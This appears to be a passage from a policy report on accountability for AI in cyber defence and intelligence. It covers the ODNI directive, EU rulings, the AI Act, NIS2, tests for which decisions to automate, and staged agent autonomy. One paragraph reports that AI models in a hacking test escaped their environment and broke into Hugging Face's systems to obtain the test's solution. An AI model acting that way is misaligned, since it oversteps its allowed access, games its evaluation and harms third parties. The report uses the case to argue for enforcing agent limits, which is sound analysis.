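US intelligence agencies have detailed written rules on who is accountable when staff use AI. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed ODNI's Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the administration changed. Under the directive, staff remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI. It also sets requirements that should help them, though most have exceptions.

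| Subject | Requirement | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Staff must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI findings | "When appropriate" |
| Notice | Recipients must learn, for example from a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive | Agencies can withhold this to protect operations, sources or security |
| Traceability | Agencies must maintain the link between inputs and outputs | As far as practicable |
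| Audit | Each agency must audit its AI periodically, and its staff must be able to verify the results | The directive sets no interval, and the agency audits itself |
| Registration | Each agency must record its models in a central register | Secret entries can go in separate registers |
| Changes | Agencies must give 30 days' notice of a planned change that could seriously disrupt another agency's work | The notice rule does not cover changes that affect only the agency itself |

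The notice rule goes further than the British standards in the previous section, which let a report leave out the methods behind it. An American official who receives an AI-influenced finding should normally know that AI played a part, but not how large a part.

The directive also requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, who oversees each system from adoption to retirement. Through that officer, the agency must have a process for identifying who is accountable when an output is unexpected or inaccurate. A similar process might have helped the water company, because somebody would have had to ask in May who was accountable for the updated agent.

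The directive makes analysts accountable for outcomes and lets them reject a finding, but it doesn't limit how many findings they have to review. An analyst with 24 seconds for each one would have little chance to use that power. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to free public AI that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, so an analyst's use of a public chatbot may fall outside the audit and registration rules.

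The directive lets agencies waive only the "minimum risk management practices" set out in a separate framework, so an agency can't use a waiver to cancel the rule that its staff stay accountable. The agency must report each waiver within three days to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties officer. A waiver has no maximum length, and the agency doesn't have to tell the public about it.

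The Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer a much broader waiver power. Its updated AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, allows the officer to waive any requirement in the policy, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the outlet, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected particularly that the waivers need no independent review and never expire. Waivers under the intelligence directive also never expire, but at least a second official learns of each one.

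### Whether the directive is still in force

Directive 505 is probably still in force, although part of what it was based on is gone. ODNI amended it after President Trump's orders of 20 January 2025 ended federal diversity programmes. Compared with ODNI's original text, the amended version removes the diversity office's role and leaves the accountability clauses unchanged.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, and its "associated guidance", which it does not list. Directive 505 relies on NSM-25 and a companion framework for its impact assessments and minimum risk practices, so it is now unclear which practices an agency has to follow and which it would need a waiver to skip.

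The new memorandum doesn't mention Directive 505, but there are good reasons to think the directive survived. Its stated legal authority comes from Acts of Congress and an older executive order, not from NSM-25. The memorandum also requires agencies to update their existing policies once new guidance appears, which suggests that those policies remain in force until then. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still includes Directive 505, but the list is on an archived website that ODNI no longer updates, with a note that all such policies are under review. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, kept by the Federation of American Scientists, marks several other directives as withdrawn or rescinded but not this one. Neither list proves much, since both could be out of date.

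The directive may well change soon. The White House ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. ODNI was already working on a framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, as Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March.

Some of the rules would still apply if ODNI withdrew the directive, because Congress requires them. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires the director to maintain policies on monitoring, auditing and documenting AI, and to review them every year. Since December 2025 it has also required testing standards that reflect the level of risk. But the statute doesn't expressly give analysts a right to reject AI findings, or give recipients a right to know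 that AI was involved. A future director could probably drop both rights, as long as the remaining policies were consistent with ODNI's ethics principles or their successors.

The new memorandum has a different accountability clause. Commanders and agency heads must answer for keeping AI use within the law on privacy and civil liberties, and for preventing its use to censor speech or embed ideological bias. The clause doesn't say who answers for an inaccurate assessment. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so anyone wronged by an agency would need to rely on some other law.

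### Three European rulings on scores about people

In the European Union, people and campaign groups have challenged scoring systems in court. In three rulings, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has defined the duties that those who use such systems have to the people they score.

The first concerned air passengers. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to pick out people for closer examination. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

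The directive requires the unit to set its criteria in advance. The court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that opaque software might make it impossible to find out why a passenger was flagged, which could deprive that passenger of an effective way to challenge the result. A person must also review every match individually. The court cited figures for 2018 and 2019 in which human review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were false matches.

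The judges said that member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for that review, and that the units must keep records so that others can check whether the processing was lawful. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities should prefer the reviewer's result. If a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must also be able to do so, unless state security is at stake.

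The ruling interprets one directive and doesn't ban machine learning from security work in general. If engineers train a model once, test it and then freeze it, the model doesn't change its own criteria, so it may be allowed. But the court's concern about opacity would also apply to a frozen model if nobody could explain its matches.

*SCHUFA* (2023) concerned a common defence, that a score is only advice and somebody else decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan after a poor report asked the agency for details. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

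The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the SCHUFA case, brought by a woman in Germany who had been refused a loan, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender would be unable to.

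The ruling means that adding a person at the end of a process does not necessarily make the decision human. An official who accepts nearly every recommendation may be drawing strongly on the score, even if they sign each decision. The court didn't say how much reliance counts as strong. The GDPR permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

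*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) established what kind of explanation a person can demand. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found the customer's credit insufficient. The firm that ran the check, now part of Dun & Bradstreet, resisted explaining it, citing trade secrecy.

The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the "what would change the verdict" explanations that did well in Rajhans's small study of security analysts.

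A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the two sides' interests. The customer therefore has no automatic right to the algorithm, but the firm can't decide alone what to keep secret. The right also applies only when there is an automated decision about a person.

All three rulings protect people whom a system wrongly flags or marks down. They would do little for the water company's 80,000 customers, who suffered because the system failed to flag somebody else. Those customers would rely on the GDPR's separate duty to keep personal data secure. In a 2023 case over the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove inadequate security, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. The water company would struggle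 to prove this if it had never tested the updated agent.

### Oversight and logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets duties in advance for anyone who builds or uses a "high-risk" AI system. The category includes credit scoring, several police uses, and systems that assess whether a traveller poses a security risk.

The maker must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirements for authority and support oblige the employer to do more than appoint someone to the role.

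High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and both the maker and the user must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the water company, which discovered the theft after three weeks, but not for a case where an intruder stayed hidden for a year.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

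Much of the work described in earlier sections will remain outside the Act even then. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. An intelligence agency's warning model is therefore exempt, although the Act would apply if the police began using the same model for ordinary crime. The water company's agent falls outside for a different reason. AI used as a safety component of a water supply counts as high-risk, but under the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cyber security should not qualify as safety components.

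### Software flaws and the duties of management

A list of 10,000 software flaws describes machines, so nobody can use the GDPR to contest a flaw's rank. The ranking may affect thousands of people if an attacker uses that flaw, but it is not a decision about any of them. Closing an alert is usually not a decision about a person either.

Many security products give each employee a risk score based on their logins and downloads, and that score is personal data. If a company automatically suspended everyone who scored above 90, or a manager suspended nearly all of them, a suspended employee could cite *SCHUFA* to argue that the score itself was the decision. The AI Act also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, so a security product could count as high-risk if an employer used it for that purpose.

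For everything else, the law mainly regulates how organisations manage risk. The EU's NIS2 Directive (2022) covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and drinking water. They must take appropriate measures against cyber risks, including handling vulnerabilities, dealing with incidents and checking whether their defences work. The directive doesn't require them to use CVSS, EPSS or any other score.

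It does make the management body, usually the board, answerable for the result. This body must approve the measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and its members must take training. National law must allow them to be held liable for the organisation's failures. For the most important organisations, which would include a large water company, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If other enforcement fails, the authorities can seek to temporarily ban the chief executive from managing the organisation.

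After becoming aware of a significant incident, the organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must include the likely root cause. A hurried investigator might accept that the analyst confirmed the closure, but a regulator could also ask what the board knew about the agent's accuracy. Answering "97% resolved" would suggest that the board had approved the security measure without overseeing it.

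These duties fit the water company's failure better than a right to contest a score would, because most of the causes were management decisions. But a regulator judges whether the measures were appropriate and proportionate, and even a well-run company will miss some attacks. Enforcement also depends on national law, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting NIS2.

### What a decision-owner needs

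The board could reduce the confusion by naming an owner for each important decision before anything goes wrong. At the water company, one such decision is whether a 24-second check is enough to accept the agent's verdicts. If the board makes the head of security operations responsible for this decision but she lacks the means to make it properly, she will take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent, just as the analyst would.

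She needs information that could change her mind, such as the number of alerts the agent closed after an empty search and the results of staged logins with a stolen test password. The 97% figure would look the same whether or not the agent was missing attacks. She also needs to hear about changes to the agent before they take effect. The Pentagon's new rules for AI-assisted software are a useful model. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must record the models and versions they use, and outside AI services can be approved only if officials can audit and monitor them. A company can put similar terms in its contract with the vendor.

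Reviewers also need enough time to review. The Pentagon rules make developers fully accountable for code that AI writes, and require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. That works only if the change can wait for the review. If the vendor installs updates automatically overnight, the head of security operations would be approving changes that had already been made. The company could replace the analyst's 300 confirmations with 12 full checks of ten minutes each, which take the same two hours. The other 288 closures would then have no human reviewer, and the company should record that, which is more honest than putting a name beside each one.

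Competence here means knowing how this system fails. The head of security operations should know that a search may come back empty because the account name was wrong, but she doesn't need to know how to build a language model. The board could test her by asking her to explain one attack that the agent missed in the staged tests and what she changed afterwards. If she can't answer, she needs training or an adviser who works for the company, not the vendor.

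The power to refuse is often the hardest to provide. Suppose the staged logins go badly and she wants analysts to examine every alert the agent would close. At ten minutes each, 300 alerts would take 50 hours a night, and she has one analyst on an eight-hour shift. She is formally free to refuse, but the company has already spent the savings that would have paid for the alternative. To refuse in practice, she needs a realistic fallback arranged beforehand. The contract could let her return to the pre-May version, or the agent could close alerts only when it finds positive evidence that they are harmless and pass the rest to a reserve team.

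She also has to be able to use that power without permission from anyone who would lose money if she did. If she needs the finance director's approval to switch off automatic closure, the finance director is making part of the decision, and the record should name them both.

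## Which decisions can be automated and which need a person

Once an organisation has named an owner for each important decision, it still has to settle which decisions its software may take without asking. The sensible arrangement depends on the kind of decision. People who have to approve everything end up like the water company's analyst, confirming 300 closures a night. But software with no limits on what it may do can repeat a mistake on thousands of machines before anyone notices.

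### Six tests

- **Can it be undone?** Somebody must be able to reverse the effects, which is harder than reversing the command.
- **How much time is there?** Automation is worth more when the damage grows before a person could respond.
- **How unequal are the costs of the two errors?** Acting on a false alarm and ignoring a real one seldom do the same harm.
- **How new is the situation?** Good past results are weak evidence about cases unlike the ones that produced them.
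- **Can anyone check the output?** An organisation can measure a system's errors only if somebody later finds out which outputs were right.
- **Does it turn on values or risk tolerance?** No record of accuracy can settle how much danger to patients a hospital should accept in order to protect their records.

| Decision | Undone? | Time | Costlier error | New? | Checkable? | Values? | Who decides |
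|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering a repair queue | Yes, at once | Days | Ranking a dangerous flaw low | Seldom | Partly, from later attacks | Only in the weights and cut-off | Software, using weights that people set |
| Closing a low-level alert | Only if someone reopens it | Minutes to hours | Closing a real one | Sometimes | Seldom | Little | Software, for kinds of alert it has been tested on |
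| Isolating a laptop | Yes, in minutes | Seconds to minutes | Leaving an intruder connected | Sometimes | Yes, the same day | Little | Software, within limits |
| Shutting down a hospital system | The system yes, harm to patients no | Minutes | Either could be severe | Often | Partly | Yes | A person |
| Accepting a known risk for a year | Yes, until an attack | Weeks | Depends on the loss | Sometimes | Not for months | Yes | A named manager |
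| Publicly blaming a state | No | Days to weeks | A false accusation | Often | Seldom | Yes | Ministers |

The tests don't have equal weight. A decision should stay with a person if it could cause serious, irreversible harm or involves a choice about values, however well the system does on the other tests. Lack of time is a reason to look for a smaller, reversible step, such as blocking one connection while people decide about the whole server, but it doesn't by itself justify handing the decision to software.

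### The hard cases

Isolating a laptop means cutting it off from the network so that an intruder can't use it to reach other machines. Doing this at once is better than waiting for approval when:

chance the alarm is real × extra harm from waiting > chance it is false × harm of acting wrongly

Suppose approval takes 20 minutes, during which a real intruder has a 10% chance of reaching a server and doing £400,000 of damage. If the alarm is real, the expected loss from waiting is £40,000. Isolating a harmless laptop wastes about £200 of an employee's time, so the software should isolate a laptop without approval if there is more than about a 0.5% chance that the alarm is real. In the earlier triage example, 9% of flagged alerts were real, so automatic isolation would be worthwhile even though ten out of every eleven isolated laptops would be harmless. The calculation assumes that mistakes are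 independent and that each laptop matters only to its user, so a laptop that runs equipment in an operating theatre needs a different rule.

Letting software close low-level alerts is riskier than it seems, because people seldom review closed alerts, so the decision is often final. The label "low-level" can also be wrong. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because they may be the first sign of a second, more damaging intrusion. A team should therefore automate the closing of one kind of alert at a time, and only while it keeps measuring how many threats the software misses, using random samples of closed alerts and staged attacks.

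The same formula gives a very different answer for a hospital's patient-record system. Suppose a needless shutdown would do £2 million of harm, and waiting ten minutes for approval would add £500,000 to the expected damage from a real attack. Shutting the system down at once is then better only if the alarm is at least 80% likely to be real. The £2 million is also a poor guide because it puts a price on delayed treatment. Even if staff can restart the system in an hour, they can't undo a wrong dose given without the patient's records. The hospital can still save time by deciding beforehand which parts software may disconnect, such as the link between the office network and the wards. It also has to decide beforehand what happens if the duty manager and the senior doctor don't answer the phone.

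Accepting a known risk for a year needs a person's judgement, because the decision depends on how much the organisation can afford to lose as well as on the expected loss. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance each month of causing a £500,000 loss. Over a year the chance is about 11% and the expected loss is £57,000, so a £70,000 repair costs more than it saves on average. A large company could reasonably leave the flaw open, but a charity with £300,000 in the bank might pay for the repair, because the loss would close it. Software can safely cancel an acceptance, however, as soon as there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw.

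The decision to publicly accuse a state fails nearly every test for automation. Software can help investigators gather the evidence, but even if the investigators were certain, ministers would have to decide whether the accusation was worth revealing how the investigators knew and risking retaliation.

### Attackers' speed and the harm of waiting

The best argument for automation is that attackers often act before a person can approve a response. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, cites data from the security company Rapid7 showing that exploitation began three days after disclosure on average in the third quarter of 2026, though the data cover only 43 flaws. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) tracked 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers used 36% within a day of publication and another 27% within the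 week.

Some attacks begin before defenders could have known about the flaw. VulnCheck found that 29% of the flaws first exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, up from 24% in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Some of those flaws were already public, because a vendor's notice can come out before the CVE entry. Mandiant estimates that exploitation now begins a mean of seven days before the patch, compared with 63 days after it in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that spies used secretly for months can greatly lower the mean, so the timing for a typical flaw may have changed much less.

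Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports that the mean time from discovery to exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026, based on the Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation. Much of that fall could come from how the average is calculated. A flaw published in 2026 can't yet have been attacked for the first time a year later, so the 2026 average includes only the quick cases and will rise as slower ones appear. The Zero Day Clock avoids this problem in its comparison of severity and attacks by following flaws from every year for the same 90 days.

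VulnCheck's median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, mentioned in the first section, also seems inconsistent with Rapid7's three days, most likely because VulnCheck counts old flaws that attackers started using years after publication. All of these figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use, so quickly and automatically fixing every flaw would mostly be wasted effort.

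Once an intruder is inside, the time available to respond can be far shorter. Criminal groups often specialise. One breaks in and passes the access to another, which may install ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An analyst cannot approve a response in 22 seconds, but the hand-off comes before the damage, so a team may have longer than that to contain the attack.

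AI is only part of the reason for this speed. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI, and only 8% of the threat reporting in Rapid7's data describes attackers using AI operationally. SecurityWeek reported in July that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had "not yet seen fully autonomous attacks" across a whole intrusion. But a 22-second hand-off leaves defenders equally little time whether or not AI caused it.

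Defenders take much longer to repair flaws. The credit-rating company Moody's found that known exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Verizon's median for full patching rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025 (SecurityWeek, 2026). By contrast, customers of the security company Synack cut their average repair time from 63 days to 38 (Help Net Security, 2026, *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours*), but organisations that pay for continuous testing are probably keener than most to fix flaws.

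Removing an approval would barely shorten those delays. If a repair takes 43 days, including one day waiting for a signature, automatic approval cuts it to 42, still long after an attack that begins on day three. Most of the benefit would come from automatic temporary protection, such as blocking outside access to the vulnerable feature while staff test the patch. That step takes minutes, and staff can reverse it.

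### When automatic action spreads a mistake

In April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update that mistook an essential Windows file, svchost.exe, for a virus. On many computers running Windows XP, the software quarantined the file automatically and without delay, as it was designed to do with a real virus, and the machines lost their network connections or kept restarting. According to press reports at the time, hospitals in Rhode Island postponed non-urgent operations and limited their emergency rooms to trauma patients.

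A larger failure followed in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent a faulty update to computers it protected, crashing about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed machines often couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand, in some cases over several days. An organisation that judged reversibility by how quickly the vendor could withdraw an update would have badly underestimated the harm.

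Neither failure involved a language model. An analyst asked to approve each McAfee quarantine would have seen only a message that the software had found a virus. Trying each update on a small share of machines first would probably have protected more computers than individual approvals. Both cases also show a weakness in the laptop calculation. One false isolation costs £200, but a single error can isolate 5,000 laptops at once, including those of the people who would have to fix it. An attacker could also cause this by making harmless machines behave in a way that triggers isolation.

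An AI agent may not stay within limits set only by its instructions. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described how OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave the test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, to find the test's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, and the models were not defending a network, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a security product would misbehave. It is still a good reason to enforce limits through an agent's access rights as well as its instructions. If an agent has no permission to disconnect a hospital's ward systems, its misjudgement about one of them is much less likely to do harm.

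### What national agencies advise

Australia's guidance of 27 May 2026, described in the first section, requires human approval for high-impact or state-changing actions and lets software act alone only when the action is narrow, preapproved and reversible. Isolating a laptop falls under both rules, since it changes the laptop's state and is easy to reverse. The most workable reading is that a person approves the kind of action and its limits beforehand and does not have to approve each case.

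The Australian Cyber Security Centre sees a large role for automation during an attack. AI could carry out several prepared response plans in parallel "at machine speed", while people oversee the high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the software should only propose containment. During recovery, it could start repairs by itself but would need approval to restore a system or roll back data, because either can destroy recent records. Buyers should ask vendors for measured results from real operations, such as detection and response times and the numbers of false positives and negatives. Buyers should also test how their own defences would continue to work if the AI failed. The guidance sets no numerical thresholds, so each organisation has to choose its own.

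By August the guidance had become a joint publication. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the Canadian, British, New Zealand and Australian centres as its authors. No US agency is listed, but that may be due to timing or staffing just as easily as disagreement.

US agencies did sign a more cautious document on AI agents in general, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the same four countries. It advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out much of the rapid response that the Australian guidance described later that month, since containing an intruder is rarely a low-risk task. The advice differs partly because *Careful Adoption* covers agents anywhere in an organisation, while the Australian guidance covers AI as a defensive tool.

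The May document is more specific about who decides when approval is necessary. In the version that the Australian Signals Directorate publishes, system designers or operators make that decision, never the agent. They should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Actions that need a person include resetting systems and deleting critical records, and requests to delete logs should wait until somebody has reviewed them. The document suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they run on the same model.

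Britain has gone furthest in planning for automation. The NCSC's Cyber Shield, announced in July 2026 for government networks and critical infrastructure, would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against attacks. *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists autonomous repair among the system's functions, and Futurescot describes agents that would contain breaches and fix problems automatically. Cyber Shield is a future national system, and the NCSC's current advice to organisations is closer to Australia's. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) reports that the advice covers human oversight, restricted access and the ability to halt an agent quickly. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

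The agencies therefore agree that people should approve high-impact actions. They differ mainly over how much an agent may do with lower-impact actions, and how soon. The Australian Signals Directorate would give agents more autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. To apply that advice, an organisation has to define how much assurance is enough.

### Extending authority in stages

A company could phase in software's authority to isolate laptops in four stages. The numbers below are illustrative, and a hospital would want stricter ones than a design studio.

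| Stage | What the software may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Run beside people | Record which laptops it would isolate, with no effect | Catches at least 57 of 60 staged attacks, and selects no protected machine in 300 choices |
| Recommend | Ask an analyst to approve each isolation | Analysts judge 95% of its recommendations justified, and reject at least 8 of 10 planted wrong ones |
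| Act reversibly | Isolate a laptop at once; an analyst reviews it within 15 minutes | For three months, staff reconnect 99% of harmless laptops within 30 minutes, and false isolations stay within the agreed budget |
| Act alone within limits | Isolate up to 20 ordinary staff laptops an hour; analysts review a sample the next day | None, but the company can withdraw the authority |

Catching 57 of 60 staged attacks is a rate of 95%, though the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. The second stage includes planted errors to test whether analysts are simply approving everything. Isolating a laptop counts as "justified" if the evidence warranted it at the time, even if the laptop turns out to be harmless, as most of them may.

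Not every decision should go through all four stages. Software that reorders a repair queue can reach the last stage quickly, but software should never do more than recommend when the decision is whether to accept a risk or blame a state for an attack. A hospital could set the same limit for its patient-record system and still let software disconnect office laptops without a person's approval.

The company also needs to write the conditions for withdrawing authority before it grants any, while nobody has an incentive to excuse a bad month:

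- If the software isolates a protected machine or exceeds its permissions even once, it goes back to running without effect.
- If it catches fewer than 16 of the 20 staged attacks in a month, it goes back to recommending.
- If the supplier changes the model or its instructions, it runs without effect until it has passed the first test again.
- If it reaches 20 isolations in an hour, it pauses and calls the manager on duty.

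The monthly test is a compromise between false alarms and missed declines. Software that still catches 95% of attacks would fail it by chance about once in 400 months. If the true rate had fallen to 70%, the software would fail in about three months out of four, so passing one month doesn't prove that it still works as well as before.

The hourly limit would have contained a mistake like McAfee's, but it would also interrupt the response to a real attack on 200 laptops. The manager on duty therefore needs the power to raise the limit and a few facts to inform that decision, such as whether the isolated machines share a recent software update. If they do, the update may be the cause.

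Withdrawing the software's authority to act also creates work for people, so the company needs a fallback like the water company's reserve team. In the triage example, analysts would need about 18 hours to examine each day's 110 flagged alerts at ten minutes each.
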